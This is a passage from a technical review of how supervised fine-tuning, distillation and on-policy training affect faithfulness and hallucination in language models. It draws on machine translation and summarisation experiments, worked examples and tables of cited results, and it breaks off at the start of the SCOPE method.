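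Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method that uses this weight, did much better than plain SFT in their experiments. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 15.4% before training, 11.4% after plain SFT and 22.5% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. It scored 19.1% after SFT on modified data, in which they replaced as many expert solutions as they could with correct ones in the model's own words. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 21.7% and improved to 23.2% with plain SFT, 36.6% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 30.3% with SFT on the modified data. *Towards On-Policy SFT* combines a changed loss with training text closer to the model's own, and reports that models generalise about as well as with DPO. Neither result involves faithfulness to a document.

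Even a perfect correction would only make the training text equivalent to the model's own samples, mistakes included, without any check against the source. SFT on all of a model's own samples produces no change on average, so making the model more faithful would still require a score that separates supported text from unsupported text.

### Copying a habit without the ability

Large updates and skewed weights are problems of wording and probability. A student can also go wrong by learning exactly what its teacher does.

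Suppose a model summarises reports that contain figures. It can copy a figure ("£2.1 million"), compute one ("closed for about four months") or invent one. Assume that copied figures are always right and that the source never supports invented ones. The rates in this example are hypothetical.

| | Copies | Computes | Invents | Share of computed figures that are wrong | Unfaithful figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
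| Student before training | 90% | 8% | 2% | 40% | 5.2% |
| Teacher | 20% | 78% | 2% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Student with the teacher's habits | 20% | 78% | 2% | 40% | 33.2% |

The last column is the share of figures that are invented plus the share that are computed wrongly. For the student before training, this is 2% + 8% × 0.4 = 5.2%. The student often makes mistakes when it computes a figure, but it rarely computes one. The teacher computes most of its figures and usually gets them right. Once the student computes as often as the teacher, a third of its figures are unfaithful, even though the teacher's text was more faithful than the student's own text before training.

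Cleaning the data would hardly help. Even if a perfect checker removed every unfaithful figure from the teacher's summaries, the student would learn to compute figures 79% of the time and never to invent them. 31.7% of its figures would still be wrong.

The example assumes that training changes the student's habits but not its ability, which is generally too pessimistic. SFT also trains the student to get the digits right, because they are target tokens too. But the student probably learns the habit of computing figures more easily than it learns to compute them correctly, because the decision to compute is similar in every document, while the correct figure differs each time. To be as faithful as before, the student in the example would have to cut its error rate on computed figures from 40% to about 4%. The same arithmetic applies when a teacher adds background facts the student does not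 know.

Reverse KL reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If the student still gets 40% of its computed figures wrong and still invents 2% of its figures, forward KL is lowest when the student copies and computes as often as the teacher does. Reverse KL is lowest when the student copies 38% of its figures and computes 60%, because it penalises the student for writing wrong figures that the teacher would seldom write, but also for copying much more often than the teacher. At that optimum, 26% of the student's figures are unfaithful, five times as many as before training.

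Indirect evidence suggests that a student needs a teacher suited to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a capable teacher's text may be too long, too complex or too different in style for a small student to absorb, and advises choosing the teacher to suit the student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers, the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with and without extra reinforcement learning. Students learned faster at first from weaker teachers, but this early speed did not predict their final performance. A teacher's value depended on whether its probabilities distinguished the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and the best teacher was neither the easiest to imitate nor the strongest. These experiments tested reasoning and used text the student wrote, so they support the general idea of a mismatch but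 not the figures in the example.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the correct prefixes a model is given in training and the prefixes it generates itself in use. The theory comes from imitation learning, where a system such as a self-driving car learns by copying an expert's actions. If the car drifts slightly off course, it encounters views of the road that the expert never saw, and may steer worse as a result.

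Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. Let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in situations the expert reaches. Then

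$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

At each step the learner has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake, and in the worst case every later step then goes wrong too. A first mistake at step one leads to $T$ mistakes in total, one at step two leads to $T-1$, and so on, so the expected total is roughly $T^2\epsilon/2$. Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which an error rate of 2% after correct inputs leads to 0.98 expected mistakes over ten steps, compared with 0.20 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

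A summary should suffer less than the worst case, because the document is still there to consult after a mistake. Suppose a model writes ten-sentence summaries. Each sentence has a 2% chance of being unfaithful if all earlier sentences are faithful, and a 20% chance if any earlier one is not. The chance that the first $t-1$ sentences are all faithful is $0.98^{t-1}$, so the expected number of unfaithful sentences is

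$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left[0.02\cdot 0.98^{t-1} + 0.20\left(1-0.98^{t-1}\right)\right] \approx 0.35$$

If earlier errors had no effect on later ones, the expected number of errors in a ten-sentence summary would be 0.20. With that effect, the error rate rises from 2% in the first sentence to 5% in the tenth. A twenty-sentence summary then has 1.01 expected errors, nearly three times as many as a ten-sentence summary with the same effect.

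In this model, compounding adds errors only to summaries that already contain one. The chance that a ten-sentence summary contains at least one error is therefore 18.3% with or without compounding. Compounding would affect a score averaged over sentences, but not a pass/fail score for whole summaries.

The quadratic bound uses the learner's error rate in the expert's situations. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. For a summary with one wrong month, $u$ may be small. To train the learner in the situations it reaches, their method, DAgger, lets it act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. On-policy distillation applies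 a similar idea to language models. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied the theory to text generation and measured how errors accumulate.

### Does length matter at all?

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to distrust imitation from fixed data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound overstates the problem. Behaviour cloning is the imitation-learning term for training on a fixed set of the expert's actions, and SFT is one example.

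Their argument rests on the SFT loss. The sum of the log-probabilities of a text's tokens is the log-probability of the whole text, so minimising the loss fits the distribution of whole texts rather than a series of separate decisions. Standard statistical results then bound the distance between the student's distribution and the teacher's in terms of $n$, the number of training texts. For a deterministic teacher, which always writes the same output for a given input, they derive

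$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$J$ is an expected score, so higher is better, and $R$ is the largest possible total score for one text. $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce, $|\Pi|$ is its size, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Text length does not appear in the bound, so ten times as many training texts make it ten times smaller whether the texts have 50 tokens or 500. For a teacher that samples its words, as language models usually do, the main term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten times the data makes it about three times smaller.

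This does not contradict the ten-sentence example, where the error rates of 2% and 20% are given. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, enough training text would make the overall difference from the teacher small in spite of any compounding. The assumptions are demanding:

- Some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly.
- The student uses the same weights at every position, as language models do, so that $|\Pi|$ does not grow with length.
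- The total score has a fixed maximum. One mark for a wholly faithful summary satisfies this. A count of faithful sentences does not, because its maximum grows with length.
- The documents in use come from the same distribution as the training documents.

The first assumption is plausible when the teacher and student have the same architecture, but doubtful when a small model learns from a large one or from people. The last assumption rules out input shift. The bound compares the student with its teacher, so a student that reproduces all of an unfaithful teacher's additions can still satisfy it perfectly.

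Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task from 50 steps to 500. It did grow with length in the one language task, in which a small transformer learned from another to close brackets in the right order. They think this is because longer bracket sequences need a more complex model, and the teacher's weights did grow with length. The explanation is reasonable, but longer documents may also need more complex models.

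Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose the best possible student is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the teacher, on Foster and colleagues' scale for whole texts. Next-token training can return a student at a distance of about $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and 300 tokens, the distance could be on the order of 0.3. They prove that any loss that sums a separate term for each token has this weakness in the worst case, including the losses used when a teacher labels the student's own text. A method that avoids it exists in theory but takes too much computation to use.

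### Teachers that make mistakes

On-policy distillation still tends to beat SFT when student and teacher share an architecture, as they often do. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that the teacher makes occasional mistakes. In their model, the teacher writes each token as a perfect expert would with probability $1-\eta$ and draws it from some other distribution with probability $\eta$. The student tries to match the perfect expert but sees only the noisy teacher.

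A student that learns from fixed text needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. This is because, if each token is corrupted with probability $\eta$, a text of $H$ tokens escapes corruption with a probability of only about $(1-\eta)^H$. If the student writes the text and can ask the noisy teacher about each position, the number grows no faster than $H^2$. For texts of 500 tokens, the exponential factor is about 25,000 when $\eta$ is 2%, but that rate corrupts ten tokens in an average text. When $\eta$ is 0.1%, or one corrupted token in every two texts, the factor is only about 1.7.

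The experiments compared on-policy training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sums of 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems. The teacher was made noisier by corrupting its answers or by raising its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. On-policy training did much better than SFT with the noisy teacher and about equally well with the clean one. The result suggests that a teacher's rare unsupported additions matter more for faithfulness in long outputs.

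Having the teacher score the student's text has its own weakness, because the teacher's probabilities depend on the prefix. Suppose the student has written "The Eastgate bridge closed in October and will reopen in March after". A good teacher might give a high probability to "five months", which fits the mistake but not the report. Moving the student closer to the teacher at that point would lower the KL divergence but preserve the error. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) presents evidence that training on incorrect prefixes can reinforce errors in this way, and finds that accuracy need not improve as the student approaches the teacher. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the teacher's guidance weakens at later positions as the student's text diverges from what the teacher would write.

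Reusing the student's old text causes a different problem. Liu, Wei and Zimmert construct a case with two candidate students. The better one would do badly after a certain prefix but almost never writes it, while the worse one writes it often. The better student has the higher loss on the worse student's text, so training can keep choosing the worse one in every round. To correct this, they give each prefix an importance weight, capped at 1 to reduce variance.

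### What each account predicts

| Account | Where errors should appear | Which training text should do harm | Would a better teacher help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable tokens | Anywhere, including on documents unlike those in training | Text the starting model finds improbable, even if it is faithful | Only if its wording is closer to the student's |
| Habits without ability | In the kinds of statement that training made more common, even in the first sentence | Text that relies on skills or knowledge the student lacks | No, if it relies on them more heavily |
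| Compounding errors | Late in the output, especially after another error | Long texts that contain no mistakes to recover from | Only a little, if its text is still error-free; scoring the student's own text should help more |
| The teacher's mistakes | In the same kinds of statement where the teacher makes them | Unfaithful text | Yes, if it is more faithful |

An experimenter could separate the first two accounts by having the student reword the teacher's summaries, without changing their claims, before training on them. Rewording makes the tokens more probable to the student but keeps the computed figures. If the loss of faithfulness disappears, the wording was responsible. If it remains, the habits are more likely the cause. To test for compounding, the experimenter could replace the first half of each output with a faithful prefix and see whether the second half improves. Counting late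 errors would not be enough, because later sentences may cover harder details. The starting model would need the same test for comparison.

None of these derivations proves that training on another writer's text must make a model less faithful. The gradient is as large for a correction as for a mistake, and the quadratic bound is a worst case. In the copying example, training could also make the student more faithful. If the teacher copied 97% of its figures, computed 1% and invented 2%, a student that learned those habits would reduce its share of unfaithful figures from 5.2% to 2.4% without getting any better at arithmetic. The effect depends on what the training text teaches the student to do and whether the student can do it.

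## Machine translation experiments

The source sentence determines almost everything a translation should contain, so unsupported content is easier to recognise than in summarisation, where two faithful summaries of the same document can have little in common. Translation researchers have also long trained models on machine-written text. In sequence-level distillation, a large teacher translates the source sentences of a training set, and a smaller student learns from these translations instead of the human ones. In backtranslation, a model translates human text from the target language into the source language, and developers train a model with the machine translations as inputs and the original human text as outputs.

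Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021. They used small translation models trained from scratch, so they are better evidence about mechanisms than about current systems.

### Hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other domains: IT, law, subtitles and the Koran. They also trained German-to-Romansh models on 100,000 pairs of legal sentences and tested them on blogs.

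Two native German speakers rated the English translations for fluency and adequacy. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one model translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44 for fluency and 0.54 for adequacy.

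The experiment compared standard training, which is SFT on human translations, with Minimum Risk Training (MRT), which uses the model's own translations. MRT starts from a model that has already had standard training. For each source sentence $x$ with human translation $y$, it works as follows:

1. Sample four translations from the model.
2. Give each sampled translation $\tilde{y}$ a loss $\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$, equal to 1 minus its BLEU score. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with the human one.
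3. Rescale the model's probabilities so that they sum to 1 over the set $S$ of sampled translations. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the more probable ones dominate:

$$\tilde{P}(\tilde{y}\mid x) = \frac{P(\tilde{y}\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S} P(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

4. Average the losses, using these probabilities as weights. The result is the risk:

$$R = \sum_{\tilde{y}\in S} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y}\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

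5. Adjust the model's weights to lower the risk.

The derivative of the risk with respect to a translation's log-probability is $\alpha\tilde{P}(\Delta - R)$. Training therefore pushes up the probability of translations whose loss is below the risk and pushes down the probability of the others. In the example below, the human translation is "The bridge closed in November." The probabilities are invented, the losses come from a smoothed version of BLEU, and $\alpha$ is 1.

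| Sampled translation | Rescaled probability | Loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in November. | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| The bridge shut in November. | 0.25 | 0.51 | +0.03 |
| The bridge closed in October. | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Do not drive or use machines. | 0.20 | 0.84 | +0.09 |

The risk is 0.39. The update discourages the hallucination most strongly, but it slightly favours the wrong month, "October", over the harmless "shut", because the version with "October" shares a longer unbroken run of words with the human translation. MRT with a BLEU loss is therefore better suited to preventing completely unrelated translations than to correcting small unfaithful details.

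Wang and Sennrich ran both methods with and without label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over other words during standard training.

| Training | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, medical | BLEU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35% | 9.7 | 2% | 58.3 |
| Standard, then MRT | 29% | 10.2 | – | 58.4 |
| With label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 1% | 58.9 |
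| With label smoothing, then MRT | 26% | 12.0 | – | 58.8 |

A dash means there was no count. Each figure for the other domains comes from 500 translations, and both reductions are statistically significant. MRT made almost no difference to BLEU on medical text, so an ordinary test on that text would not have shown its benefit. For Romansh, MRT raised BLEU on the blogs by 0.7 with label smoothing and by 0.1 without it.

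Exposure bias explains at most part of the hallucination. After minimum risk training (MRT), which avoids exposure bias, the models still hallucinated on more than a quarter of sentences from other domains. Changing the domain had a much larger effect, raising the hallucination rate from 1–2% to about a third.

The two causes also interact. Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave, token by token, to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the standard model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two probabilities were about the same, so a model that had started an unrelated sentence was likely to continue it. On medical text, the gap at the first few tokens was much larger, and the model was less likely to start the wrong sentence. Minimum risk training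 (MRT) widened the gap at later tokens.

This also helps explain why a more thorough search can produce worse translations. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial translations at each step. A larger $k$ keeps more sentences that are unrelated to the source and have improbable openings, and some of these end up with the highest score because their later tokens are probable. For the model with label smoothing, the hallucination rate rose from 27% at $k=1$ to 39% at $k=50$. After MRT, it rose from 24% to 32% over the same range.

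### What made the difference in MRT

Besides changing the prefixes the model trains on, minimum risk training (MRT) scores whole translations and gives the model extra training. Either of these might have reduced the hallucinations.

A follow-up with several reinforcement learning methods helps separate these effects, though only for overall quality. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, took a German-to-English model trained on one dataset and adapted it to another. In the simplest method, the model sampled one translation, and training raised that translation's probability in proportion to its BLEU score. A variant subtracted the average score from each translation's score, so translations that scored below average became less likely.

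| Further training on the new data | BLEU ($k=5$) | BLEU ($k=50$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Own translations as targets, no score | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Own translations, same reward for all | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Own translations, BLEU as reward | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| The same, minus the average reward | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| MRT with five samples | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| SFT on human translations | 29.4 | 29.5 |

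Training on the model's own text without an informative score brought no improvement, and a lower learning rate added only about 0.1 BLEU. This fits the theoretical result that SFT on all of a model's own samples has no effect on average. SFT on human translations from the new dataset did best, although that text was off-policy.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that their methods might reduce hallucinations too, because translation quality dropped less as the beam grew. But they did not measure hallucinations, and the evidence is weak because the starting model lost only 0.25 BLEU when the beam size $k$ increased from 5 to 50, and the model trained with SFT on human translations lost none.

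Wang and Sennrich's explanation was that standard training makes a model rely too much on its prefix. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) tested this by dividing the credit for each predicted token between the source and the prefix. The model trained with MRT relied more on the source than the one with standard training. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also increased reliance on the source. When the researchers gave a model a prefix from an unrelated sentence, the source's share of the credit fell sharply, even if the prefix was only one token long.

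Those prefixes were artificial, and real hallucinations look different inside the model. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations in an English-to-Chinese model by misspelling words, changing their capitalisation or inserting a token at the start of the source. The source's share of the credit was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in normal translations, but the hallucinating model drew on the same small group of source words from step to step. MRT may still reduce hallucinations, but these cases don't fit the explanation that a model hallucinates simply because it uses its source too little.

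### Do errors accumulate?

If exposure bias makes errors accumulate, as the theory of compounding errors allows, a model should write worse after its own prefix than after a human one, and the difference should grow with the length of the prefix. He, Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), which appeared in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They used models trained on Wikipedia articles, with no source text to translate or summarise.

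Each model received a short opening from a real article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens of either the real article or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, real prefixes improved the result by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow consistently with prefix length. Human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5 differed between the two kinds of prefix by 0.02 to 0.04 for quality and by 0.11 to 0.13 for consistency with the context.

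In a test that resembles distillation, they trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from a 16-layer model and compared the two models' probabilities for the next word. The gap between those probabilities was only about 1% to 3% larger after prefixes generated by the small model than after prefixes generated by the large one. After shuffled prefixes, it was almost 90% larger.

Models also recovered from bad prefixes. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered the quality of the next 20 tokens by 6% to 10%, but the effect faded as the model generated more text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. Arora and colleagues concluded the opposite, that errors accumulate and make the generated text worse.

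Self-recovery is less reassuring for translation than for open-ended writing. There, a model recovers if it returns to sensible text after a bad prefix, but a translation model may return to sensible text without translating the source. A fluency test would count "Do not drive or use machines" as a success even when it is unrelated to the source. A test for translation would have to check whether the text after a bad prefix returns to the source's content.

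### How distillation multiplies a teacher's errors

Exposure bias can arise even when every training translation is correct. Large translation datasets also contain wrong pairs, often because automatic tools matched sentences that don't belong together. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 pairs of unrelated sentences, in four patterns, to 160,000 German–English pairs to see what the resulting models would produce.

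The first experiment tested German-to-English models on 21 source sentences. These sentences were new to the models in the first three rows below, but the other two models had seen them in training with wrong translations.

| Wrong pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | Suspected hallucinations after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 120 |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different translation | 7 hallucinations | 119 |
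| 21,000 sources sharing 21 translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 copied from the training data | 688 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different translations | 16 translations stuck in repetition | 124 |
| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong translations, word for word | 136 |

All five models scored between 33.3 and 34.0 BLEU on an ordinary test set, so that test gave almost no warning of the damage.

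For the last column, each model acted as a teacher and translated the original 160,000 source sentences, without the added noise. An automatic rule then checked the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources. It flagged a translation as a suspected hallucination if it also appeared as the translation of another source, or if it repeated a phrase much more than its source did. The original human translations had 41 such cases, those from a teacher without added noise had 120, and those from the worst noisy teacher had 688, or 0.4% of the set. These counts are only rough estimates because the rule checks the worst 1% of each set, however good or bad that 1% is.

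Raunak and colleagues also used English-to-German versions of the noisy models to backtranslate a million English sentences. The two noise patterns with 21,000 different sources produced 5,009 and 7,280 suspected hallucinations, while the two with 21 repeated sources produced 3 and 12. The researchers report no figure for a model without added noise. If the German is unrelated to the English original, a German-to-English model trained on the pair learns to produce English that its source does not support, even though a person wrote that English.

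These counts concern training data. Raunak and colleagues did not train any students on it, so they could only predict that the students would hallucinate more.

### What students inherit

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained a large teacher model on human translations for each of five language pairs, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs per language pair. They then trained two smaller models of equal size for the same number of steps. The student learned from the teacher's translations, and the baseline learned from the original human ones.

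Students scored higher than baselines on BLEU in every language pair (32.5 against 30.2 for English to German), but they also hallucinated more on average. The researchers counted two symptoms when the models translated the training sources. Below, "looping" means that a translation repeats a pair of words more than ten times, and "reused" means that the same translation appears for at least five different sources, excluding cases that a quality metric rates highly.

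| Language pair | Looping: teacher | Looping: student | Looping: baseline | Reused: teacher | Reused: student | Reused: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.012% | 0.021% | 0.014% | 0.70% | 0.65% | 0.56% |
| German–English | 0.020% | 0.032% | 0.023% | 0.61% | 0.58% | 0.49% |
| Polish–English | 0.021% | 0.044% | 0.048% | 1.20% | 1.19% | 1.11% |
| English–Polish | 0.016% | 0.037% | 0.033% | 1.74% | 1.74% | 1.61% |
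| French–German | 0.018% | 0.073% | 0.045% | 0.80% | 0.78% | 0.67% |

On average, looping was 31.0% more common in students than in baselines, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across language pairs. Reused translations were 13.8% more common, with a standard deviation of 5.0.

The two symptoms probably have different causes. Teachers reused translations at least as often as students did, which fits the idea that students inherit their teachers' mistakes. Looping can't be simple inheritance, because teachers seldom looped and did so less than either of the smaller models. Yet training on the teacher's text made a small model more likely to loop in four of the five language pairs.

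Results on unfamiliar text were less consistent. Students looped more than baselines in three of five language pairs on web text and three of four on poetry, although Dankers and Raunak, whose figures these are, write that students looped most across the board.

Students also memorised more than baselines did. The researchers looked for cases where a model produced the full training translation after seeing at most 75% of the source. Among the training translations that a model reproduced exactly, such cases were 57% more common for students than for baselines, although on average the teacher had passed on only 18.4% of the original translations unchanged. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", added the name of a website that appeared only in the missing part of the source.

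Distillation also removed errors from the training data. Where the original human translation was poor, the teacher often didn't reproduce it, and students translated those sources better than both teachers and baselines did. Students and baselines therefore trained on text that differed in both author and noise, so comparing them measures the overall effect of distillation but not how much of it comes from learning another model's wording.

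Some experiments kept the same teacher and changed only how it generated text. When the teacher used beam search instead of always choosing the most probable next token, as in the main experiment, students looped less than the baseline but still reused translations much more often. In another test, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the teacher on 500,000 examples that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as people had. Students of this teacher looped 58.9% less than ordinary students, and their BLEU scores changed by only 0.2% on average. Fine-tuning the teacher on random examples did not reduce looping.

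*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trains students on several teacher translations of each sentence. In most language pairs, these students hallucinated less than students from ordinary distillation. A student's hallucination rate therefore depends on both the choice of teacher and which of the teacher's possible translations the student learns from.

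### From small translation models to large language models

A large language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before fine-tuning for translation, so a few thousand wrong pairs might affect it less, or it might learn a teacher's habits faster. Dankers and Raunak did not test distillation from such models.

Further training can remove most hallucinations from language models that translate. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes fine-tuning on preference pairs designed to discourage them. This reduced hallucination rates by 96% on average without lowering general quality, and by 89% for three target languages that were not in the preference data. Hallucinations are so rare that the researchers had to translate huge amounts of text to find enough of them to build that data.

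The same rarity makes it hard to measure what fine-tuning does. The English-to-German student loops on 0.021% of sentences, so a test set of 2,000 would produce less than one case on average. The counts also leave out small errors, such as translating "November" as "October", which matter just as much for faithfulness. When Huang and colleagues tested their token-labelling method on translation with Qwen3-8B, they reported XCOMET quality scores instead of counting hallucinations.

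## Summarisation experiments with the model's own text as training data

A model that trains on its own summaries learns to continue the kind of text it will write in use, and has no other author to imitate. But in the translation experiments, a model learned nothing from its own text until a score distinguished better outputs from worse ones. Summarisation researchers therefore combine the model's own text with another signal, such as a teacher's probabilities, a reward or examples of what not to write. Any of these signals might make summaries more faithful, regardless of who wrote the training text.

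### Reweighting fixed summaries

An early method kept the reference summaries and changed how much each token counted. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, introduced GOLD, which weights each reference token by the probability the model already gives it. Dynamic Fine-Tuning later used the same weight for mathematics. GOLD also includes a reward $\hat{Q}_t$, so training on a reference summary $y^{*}$ moves the model's weights in the direction

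$$\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^{*}_t\mid x,y^{*}_{<t})\;\hat{Q}_t\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}_t\mid x,y^{*}_{<t})$$

In the version of GOLD that did best on most tests, the reward for a token is the sum of the probabilities that an ordinary SFT model gives to that token and the few after it. Like Dynamic Fine-Tuning, GOLD gives very little weight to tokens that are improbable under the model, whether or not the article supports them.

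With BART, a pretrained model, GOLD raised ROUGE-2 against the reference summaries from 21.3 to 22.1 on CNN/DM and from 22.1 to 22.6 on XSum. Crowd workers also compared XSum summaries from GOLD and the SFT model, choosing the one closer in meaning to the reference. They chose GOLD's in 35.0% of pairs and the SFT model's in 21.5%, with ties in the rest. The workers never saw the article, so repeating a detail from the reference that the article didn't support would have helped a summary.

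More direct evidence comes from Goyal, Xu, Li and Durrett (2022), who found that longer training on noisy summaries made models less consistent with their sources, and that giving less weight to improbable tokens substantially improved consistency (cited in Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*).

Pang and He also trained models to write questions about a passage. People's ratings of the SFT model's questions fell when the questions were longer than 14 words, while ratings of GOLD's questions stayed fairly stable. One passage mentioned George Washington as an officer's aide, and the SFT model generated a question about "george washington university". Pang and He credit the improvement to reduced exposure bias, arguing that GOLD trains on the model's own prefixes, but their approximation keeps the prefixes from the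 references. It seems more likely that GOLD makes a first mistake rarer by concentrating probability on words to which the model already gives high probability.

The researchers also trained on the model's own text, with ROUGE-2 as the reward. On CNN/DM, this raised an older SFT model's ROUGE-2 score from 17.10 to 17.35, compared with 17.81 for GOLD. They concluded that the benefit of on-policy training was unclear.

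### On-policy distillation

A ROUGE reward gives the model one number for a whole summary. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, instead have a teacher give its probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's summary. Their method mixes the student's text with fixed text and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[D(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

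Here $D(x,y)$ is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in $y$, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of text that the student generates. The divergence can be forward KL, reverse KL or a compromise between them. The update treats each sampled summary as fixed text, so the student learns better next-token probabilities but is not directly rewarded for producing easier prefixes.

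As in DAgger, the student gets guidance on prefixes that it reaches through its own mistakes.

The summarisation test used the XSum dataset. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students were T5 models with 77 million, 250 million and 800 million parameters. All had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the journalists' summaries. The teacher's ROUGE-2 score was 22, and the students started at 13.4, 17.9 and 19.6. Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did.

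The most useful comparison varies $\lambda$ while keeping the teacher, the starting student and the divergence the same. At $\lambda=0$ the teacher scores text from the dataset, and at $\lambda=1$ it scores text the student generated. Students scored higher at $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$ than at $\lambda=0$. The smallest student did better after on-policy distillation on 10,000 articles, which used no reference summaries at this stage, than after supervised distillation on the full dataset with references.

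Training on the student's own text helped, but only as measured by ROUGE-2, which scores overlap with summaries journalists wrote. The teacher had learned from those summaries too, so it would have picked up any habit the journalists had of adding facts from memory. A student could approach the teacher's ROUGE-2 score by learning the same habit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that distillation alone might not make summaries more consistent with the source documents, since large models also hallucinate.

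### A reward for entailment

For that reason, they added a reward from an entailment model, following a 2023 method by Roit and others. If $r(x,y)$ is the entailment score of summary $y$ for article $x$, training maximises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the teacher relative to the reward. Unlike the BLEU loss in minimum risk training, this reward compares the output with its source, so it should penalise a wrong month far more than a harmless change of wording.

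The experiment used the 250-million-parameter student. As the teacher's weight rose, ROUGE-2 improved more and factual consistency improved less. The student wrote the training text at every setting, so a change of author cannot explain the difference in consistency. With the reward, the student's summaries were more consistent than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger. They also had higher ROUGE-2 scores than summaries from a version of Roit's method, which keeps the student close to its starting point rather than to a teacher.

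Agarwal and colleagues describe only one measure of consistency, the entailment score they also used as the reward. Part of the gain may therefore come from the student learning to write summaries that score highly with the entailment classifier. A summary that copies one sentence from the source would earn a high reward, and the teacher term discourages this only insofar as the teacher would be unlikely to write such a summary.

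### Teaching the model what not to write

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, use model-generated text only as a bad example. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the training set in half, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the first half with ordinary SFT.
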